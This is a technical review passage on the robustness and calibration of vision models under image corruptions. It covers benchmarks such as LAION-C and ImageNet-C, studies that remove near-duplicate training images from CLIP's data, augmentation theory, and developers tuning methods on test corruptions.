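| Model | Pretraining | Clean ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 30 million images, with masking | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-H | LAION-2B | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None beyond ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |

Humans averaged 47.0% accuracy on LAION-C, and the best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Newer models have replaced both, but LAION-C scores for models from 2026 are hard to find.

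Web-scale data does not determine how the models rank. The two ViT-B models are equally accurate on clean images, but the one pretrained on LAION-2B does almost 11 points worse on LAION-C. Their different patch sizes may explain the gap.

Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C among nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, compared with about 10% on other benchmarks. That figure probably includes differences between intensities, which they deliberately made large. The average scores of four such models fall between 36.4% and 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. Models also rank in much the same order on LAION-C and ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that were at least 60% accurate on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau is 0.66, so about 83% of pairs come in the same order on both. If ImageNet-C scores reflected only exposure to the corruptions during training,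 they would not predict LAION-C scores this well.

LAION-C's corruptions may also overlap with how some models were trained. EVA and BEiT-v2 models learn by predicting the hidden patches of an image, and LAION-C's sticker corruption also hides patches. Among the 16 conventional vision models in the main results, the four trained this way score between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, while none of the other 12 scores above 24.6%. However, both BEiT-v2 models score below 12% on geometric shapes, worse than the ResNet-50, so training with hidden patches does not help with every corruption that covers part of the image.

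### Corruptions that still cause errors

A model can be vulnerable to a corruption even when its training data includes similar images. *Uniformity First* (2025) found that zero-shot CLIP is still vulnerable to ImageNet-C's corruptions and that simple changes to the text prompt do not restore its accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests recent vision-language models on 49 corruption types. Two of the most damaging, elastic distortion and zoom blur, are among ImageNet-C's original 15.

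Web photographs rarely show elastic distortion, so this result fits the exposure explanation. But upsampling (enlarging the image) does even more damage in the same benchmark, and enlarged pictures are common online. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) found that adding a denoising task to training reduced the damage from noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions on all 11 of its benchmarks, so these models had evidently not learned everything they could about such corruptions from web images.

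Developers also still use ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the image encoders it compares. This is meaningful evidence of robustness to those corruptions, but on its own it cannot show whether the model generalized to them or was trained on images that contained them.

### Removing similar images from the training data

The most direct way to test exposure is to remove the suspect images and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this for ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of ImageNet classes), ImageNet-R and four other test sets. They began with 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test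 image than that photograph was. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a drawing of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they removed all LAION images with a similarity to the drawing above 0.6. The remaining dataset was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
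| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Close to any of the six sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

A network trained only on ImageNet with the same clean accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage over such a network therefore shrinks from about 36 points to 31, roughly 85% of its original size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches help but do not explain most of CLIP's performance. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) had earlier traced CLIP's robustness to its training data by showing that captions alone did not make networks trained on ImageNet photographs more robust.

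*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from much the same group, found that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset still consisted of drawings, paintings and other renditions. The first study had removed a drawing of a dog if it closely matched a test image, but kept drawings of other animals. For the new study, the group trained a classifier to recognize renditions and used it to build a dataset of 57 million natural images with almost no renditions.

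CLIP trained on this dataset got 17.8% right on cleaned sets of renditions, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. The first model did slightly better on ordinary photographs (39.7% against 37.0%), so the natural images were not worse training data in general. The relative loss on renditions was similar for datasets of 4 to 57 million images.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs some training examples in the style of the test images, but not close copies of them. The same may be true of corruptions, in which case a model would not need to see a blurred violin in training as long as it saw other blurred objects.

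Neither study tested this, because both removed images by content or style, not by blur, noise or compression. A similar experiment on ImageNet-C would have to filter out images by their degree of damage, and there is no clear line between a soft photograph and a blurred one. Removing compressed images may be impossible, since so many web images are JPEGs.

### Calibration of web-trained models

Web training does not seem to guarantee good calibration under corruption. Minderer and colleagues included CLIP and ResNeXt networks trained on billions of images with social media hashtags in their ImageNet-C tests. On clean images, CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy, while the hashtag-trained networks were worse calibrated than ordinary ResNets of equal accuracy. Both belong to model families whose calibration held up less well on ImageNet-C than that of Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers,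 which were pretrained on large labelled datasets.

Larger studies of CLIP's calibration use natural shifts. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models and found that calibration depends on the source and number of training images. Filtering the training data for quality improved accuracy but not calibration, and fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the calibration error. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that 35 models were well calibrated under natural shifts after temperature scaling. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports ECE for several ImageNet shifts but only accuracy for individual ImageNet-C corruptions.

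In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to answer questions about images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, and to state their confidence. On 36 fairly easy questions, all three models were overconfident at every severity, and their ECE rose as the corruptions became stronger. The increase was small for blur and compression and largest for noise. These models are now old and the samples were small, but the study shows overconfidence on corruptions that are common online.

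*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assign to the words of their answers. It tested two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 food photographs under six kinds of damage. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its word probabilities usually separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did, although the result on clean images depends on a single wrong answer.

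Compression, motion blur and glare reduced Qwen2-VL's accuracy only slightly, but severe darkening with added noise reduced it from 99% to 22%. Under that corruption, stated confidence fell by only 2.9 percentage points and internal confidence by 5.7, and the expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for internal confidence. SmolVLM failed in the same condition.

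Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, with a temperature of 0.5 fitted on clean images. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, which suited a model with about 90% confidence and 99% accuracy. Scaling improved calibration in most conditions. In severe darkness, where the model was already overconfident, it raised confidence further, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

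## Building in known invariances versus training for the test

Training images can legitimately resemble test images. Wen and colleagues describe augmentation as a way to give a network prior information in the form of invariances, which means it should make the same prediction for an image and its transformed version. For example, few people would object if a developer who knows that a mirrored cat is still a cat trained the network on mirrored cats. Mintun and colleagues point to the opposite case, where a developer who knows the test corruptions can add them to the training images. The score then reflects the developer's knowledge of the test rather than how well the network handles unforeseen corruptions.

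The first position has a theorem behind it, which covers mirroring but not noise or blur.

### Averaging over a group of transforms

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, prove that averaging over a set of transforms makes estimates less variable without adding bias, provided the set is a group. A group includes doing nothing, the combination of any two of its transforms, and a transform that undoes each one. For example, mirroring and doing nothing form a group, because mirroring an image twice restores it.

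Let $X$ be a random image together with its label, and let $gX$ be the same pair after transform $g$ has changed the image. The theorem requires $gX$ and $X$ to have the same probability distribution. Take any quantity $f(X)$ with a finite variance, such as the probability that a network assigns to "cat", and average it over the group:

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}[f(gx)]$$

The average has the same mean as the original quantity, and the variance splits into two parts:

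$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_{X}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{g}\,f(gX)\bigr]$$

The last term is the variation between versions of the same image. It cannot be negative, so averaging never raises the variance. Chen and colleagues apply this to any estimate computed from a whole dataset. Averaging leaves the estimate's bias unchanged and raises neither its variance nor its expected loss under any convex loss, such as squared error.

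For example, take two photographs that occur equally often, each as often mirrored as not. A network assigns these probabilities to "cat":

| | As taken | Mirrored | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Averaging leaves the overall mean at 0.55 but reduces the variance from 0.0725 to 0.0625. It reduces the squared error by the same 0.01, whatever the true probabilities are. For example, if photograph 1 has a 60% chance of showing a cat, its squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

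Averaging can only improve the Brier score, which is also a squared error. But it can worsen the ECE by lowering confidence that was already too low, as happened when Wen and colleagues combined ensembles with mixup.

Ordinary training with augmentation averages the loss over the transforms rather than the finished predictions. Chen and colleagues show that this also reduces variance, but some of their guarantees need a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without mirroring and cropping. The augmentations raised test accuracy, and the gain was larger when the network trained on half as many images, as we would expect if the benefit comes from lower variance.

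### When the invariance is only approximate

The theorem requires a transformation to preserve the distribution of images as well as their labels. An upside-down photograph of a bird still shows a bird, but upside-down photographs are rare, so turning every image over changes the distribution. Chen and colleagues extend their results to such approximate invariances and find that averaging still reduces variance but now adds bias.

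An example adapted from theirs shows both effects. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single observation $x$. The researcher assumes that the distribution is symmetric around zero and averages $x$ and $-x$, so the estimate is always 0.

| True mean | Squared error of $x$ | Squared error of the averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
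| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

An invariance can be slightly wrong and still help here, but a badly wrong one does harm. The worst case for images is a transform that changes the correct label. The AugMix paper (Hendrycks et al.) warns, for example, that changing the colours may turn a picture of one kind of bird into a picture of another.

### Corruptions that destroy information

Chen and colleagues exclude augmentations that add noise, cover part of an image or blend two images, as mixup does. They call these methods fundamentally different from the ones they study, because adding noise cannot leave the distribution of images exactly unchanged. If a pixel's brightness has variance $v$ across images, adding independent noise with variance $s^2$ raises that variance to $v + s^2$.

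Blur fails for another reason, which is that it can't be undone. If a blur replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, the pairs (0, 100) and (50, 50) both become (50, 50), and no later operation can recover the original pair. Some AugMix operations can't be undone either, because posterising merges brightness levels and shifting pushes part of the picture out of the frame. The theorem therefore only partly supports AugMix.

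Lost information also changes what a calibrated prediction is. Let $h$ be a corruption and $z$ a corrupted image. The right probability for class $k$ is the average over all the sharp images that could have produced $z$:

$$P(Y=k \mid h(X)=z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y=k \mid X) \,\big|\, h(X)=z\bigr]$$

Suppose a blurred shape comes from a cat 70% of the time and from a dog 30% of the time, and every sharp original is unmistakable. Blurring doesn't change any label, but it lowers the right confidence from 100% to 70%. A calibrated network should therefore become less certain as images get worse. A consistency loss like AugMix's appears to work against this, because it is lowest when the clean and altered images get the same prediction.

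The conflict is milder than it looks, because when the network cannot tell a blurred cat from a blurred dog, AugMix's consistency loss favors confidence that is somewhat too high but nowhere near certainty. Suppose the network assigns "cat" a probability of 1 for the sharp cats and 0 for the sharp dogs, and both altered copies in the loss are the ambiguous blurred image. The loss averages 0.191 if the network also assigns "cat" a probability of 1 for the blurred image, and 0.150 if it assigns the calibrated value of 0.7. The minimum loss, 0.148, occurs at a probability of about 0.77.

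Memorisation is probably the greater danger. Two training photographs almost never become identical after blurring, so a large network could memorise the label of each blurred photograph and predict it with high confidence. This would give a low training loss but make the network overconfident on new images, whose labels it has not memorised.

### AugMix's calibration as the corruptions get worse

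The consistency loss does not seem to have had this effect on ImageNet-C. The effect should have made AugMix's calibration error grow quickly with severity, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe that error as "remarkably steady", although classification error kept rising.

If calibration error stays at the same low level while accuracy falls sharply, average confidence must fall too, because the error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Suppose accuracy drops from 75% to 35% between two severities and the calibration error is 8% at both. Average confidence is then at least 67% at the lower severity and at most 43% at the higher one, a drop of at least 24 points. AugMix networks evidently become less confident on worse images, at least on this benchmark.

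ImageNet-C is a favourable test for AugMix because some of its corruptions resemble AugMix's blended copies. On the dissimilar corruptions of CIFAR-10-C-bar, AugMix's confidence seemed to fall by less than one point while accuracy fell by four. However, that network was trained without the consistency loss, so the loss cannot have caused this mismatch.

An ablation would show whether the loss causes overconfidence, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured only classification error when they removed it. They also report, again without calibration figures, that comparing the original image with two altered copies works better than with one, and that a third adds little. The missing experiment, which would take little compute, is to train networks on AugMix images with and without the loss and record average confidence and accuracy at each severity, on both standard and dissimilar corruptions.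 If the loss causes overconfidence, the network trained with it should be overconfident on the most severely corrupted images, and more so than the network trained without it.

Related work suggests that the strength of the alterations matters. *Consistency Calibration* (2024) measures confidence by how far a network's predictions agree across altered copies of an image. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, weak and moderate alterations lowered the calibration error, and up to a certain strength they outperformed temperature scaling. Strong alterations worsened both calibration and accuracy. Disagreement between mildly altered copies is therefore a useful sign of uncertainty. Training a network to remove that disagreement could make it less useful, but the paper's tests used a network trained without a consistency loss, so they don't show whether this happens.

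### Knowing what will change in deployment

Using prior knowledge is easiest to defend when the developer knows how the images will differ in use. Targeted augmentations are the clearest case. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* divides the features that vary between places, such as cameras or hospitals, into misleading and useful ones. A targeted augmentation randomises the misleading features and preserves the useful ones. In wildlife photographs, for example, the exact arrangement of trees behind an animal is misleading because it identifies the camera, while the type of habitat is useful because it limits which species could appear.

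The paper analyses this with a linear model and unlimited data from each of $D$ training cameras. Let $p$ be the number of camera-dependent features, $\tau^2$ their variance between cameras, $\gamma^2$ the ratio of that variance to the variance within a camera, and $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ the strength with which the useful features predict the answer. When $D$ is smaller than $p$, the expected extra error on new cameras without augmentation is at least

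$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

With few cameras, the model can use the background to memorise which camera took a picture, which does not help with pictures from a new camera. Randomising all the camera-dependent features prevents this but also removes the useful ones. The extra error then equals the first factor, regardless of the number of cameras.

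The paper's simulations use 5 useful features, 500 misleading ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$. With 200 cameras and $\tau^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ set to 1, its formulas give an extra error of at least 0.549 without augmentation and 0.909 when everything is random. With targeted augmentation it is at most 0.053.

The real datasets show a smaller effect in the same direction. For iWildCam, the augmentation pastes each animal onto other backgrounds. For BirdCalls, a set of sound recordings, it pastes bird calls into other recordings and varies the simulated microphone settings. The table gives macro F1.

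| Augmentation | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | BirdCalls, known microphones | BirdCalls, new microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Backgrounds that suit the species or region | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

The best competing methods reached 33.3 on new cameras and 31.8 on new microphones. Ignoring habitat lowered scores by 1.8 and 4.1 points, respectively, so the designer's knowledge of what not to change also helped.

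This knowledge matters less for a network already pretrained on a lot of data. On tissue samples from a new hospital, augmentation that imitated differences in staining gave 90.5% accuracy in the main experiments, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. With a large fine-tuned CLIP model, accuracy was 96.0% without the augmentation and 97.1% with it.

A hospital that expects different stains should train its network for them, even though this could be called "training for the test," because the test differs from the training data in the same way that deployment will. The result gives little evidence of how the network would handle an out-of-focus scanner. The paper's main results are accuracy and F1, which do not show whether the network's confidence improved.

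### Broad augmentations and tuning on the benchmark

Often the developer does not know what will go wrong, so they choose a broad set of changes. AugMix mostly takes this approach, although Hendrycks and colleagues used the list of test corruptions to decide which operations to exclude. Training on a broad set can also make a network robust to changes outside that set. Hendrycks and colleagues added wave patterns to CIFAR-10 test images, one at a time from a 32 by 32 grid of frequencies. The ordinary network's error exceeded 80% for fine patterns. The AugMix network was far more robust to medium and fine patterns and no worse on coarse ones, even though none of the AugMix operations adds a wave.

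A developer can also tune a method on the benchmark itself, perhaps without training on any test corruption. The filter-selection method of Yang and colleagues needs corrupted images to identify stable filters. They tried seven ways of making these images and compared the resulting accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to newer photographs. They chose a mixture of contrast changes and noise, which gave 34.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 34.7% for RandAugment, 33.2% for colour jitter and 32.9% without the method.

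The choice made little difference, and the network never trained on these images in the usual sense. But test scores guided the choice, and the test includes both contrast and noise. A developer who makes many such choices can fit a method to the test's 15 corruptions without breaking any rule about augmentations.

### Corruptions as a second learning task

Mintun and colleagues propose treating robustness as a second learning task on top of classification. The augmentations are its training set, the corruptions are its test set, and the goal is to keep the right prediction under both. The datasets for this second task are tiny. ImageNet-C has 50,000 photographs per corruption and severity but only 15 types of corruption, and many augmentation methods combine about ten basic operations.

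AugMix's average gain on ImageNet-C-bar is 5.3 points, but its gains on the ten corruptions range from −1.3 to 25.4. If the ten were a random sample of possible corruptions, the standard error of that average would be about 2.6 points. Repeating the training changes the average error by only about 0.2 points. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of corruptions, which the usual error bars leave out.

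In ordinary machine learning, developers choose settings on a validation set and keep the test set for the end. Mintun and colleagues recommend the same split for corruptions, with validation and test corruptions that are unlike each other. Both sets of corruptions can be applied to ImageNet's validation photographs, since only the corruptions have to be new.

The four spare corruptions in ImageNet-C do not serve this purpose, because they are perceptually similar to the other 15. Speckle noise is close to the three noises in the test, and Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur. A developer who picks the method with the lowest error on these two will tend to get one that does well on the test's noises and blurs. The official rules allow this, but the validation score then reveals much of the test result.

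The leave-one-out tests by Geirhos and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues removed only one corruption at a time, so similar ones stayed in training. A stricter test would leave out whole families. To find out whether robustness to noise comes from anything other than training on similar corruptions, researchers would have to remove every kind of noise and every augmentation close to it, then do the same for blur and the other families. They should group corruptions by measured similarity rather than by name, because glass blur behaves more like noise than like a blur for the augmentations that Mintun and colleagues measured.

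Papers could also report how close their augmentations come to each test corruption, alongside error and calibration error. Mintun and colleagues argue that similar transforms deserve the same care as identical ones, and MSD measures that similarity. Readers could then check whether a method's low ECE comes only from the corruptions closest to its training images. However, MSD is too unreliable for some corruptions to be used as a rule for deciding what to exclude.

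### Costs, objections and current practice

Leaving out families requires more training. With four families and five training runs for each, a method needs 20 networks instead of five. Splitting 15 corruptions between validation and test also leaves few in each set, which makes the averages even less certain. Researchers would need many more corruptions, and a new test set no longer counts as new once other researchers start designing methods with it in mind.

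A more basic objection is that an unfamiliar corruption may not be important. Choosing test corruptions only because they differ from the training augmentations can favour patterns that no camera produces, while a car maker needs to know about rain and glare. Withholding a known hazard from training to avoid overlap with the test would make the product worse. Keeping the two sets separate suits claims about unforeseen corruptions, and a developer who makes no such claim can reasonably ignore it.

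Strict separation could also discourage broad augmentation, which is one of the better ways to prepare a model for unforeseen corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar augmentations raises error much less than adding a few similar ones lowers it, so covering more kinds of change does little harm. If a set of augmentations came close to every corruption that could occur, its resemblance to the test would no longer be a reason to distrust the score.

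Practice in 2025 and 2026 looks mixed, though a few papers cannot show what is usual. Hu and colleagues measured calibration only on the standard CIFAR corruptions. The 2026 study of anomaly detection retrained its system without the overlapping operations. Yang and colleagues follow half of the proposal, because they test on dissimilar corruptions but made design choices on the standard ones. Their main comparison covers 11 ImageNet networks, each with and without their method, on four test sets. The average reductions in mCE are:

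| Test set | Corruptions | Average reduction in mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Standard 15 | 3.7 |
| ImageNetV2-C | Standard 15, on newer photographs | 3.0 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | 12 that simulate effects in three dimensions | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 10 unlike the standard ones | 1.1 |

The method keeps most of its gain when the photographs change, but less than half when the corruptions change. On ImageNet-C-bar, four of the 11 networks get slightly worse. A point of mCE is not exactly comparable between test sets, and the method may suit the standard corruptions better for reasons unrelated to tuning. Still, we would expect this pattern if the scarce data are corruption types rather than photographs. The comparison covers only accuracy and mCE, so it does not show whether the method's calibration gains shrink in the same way.
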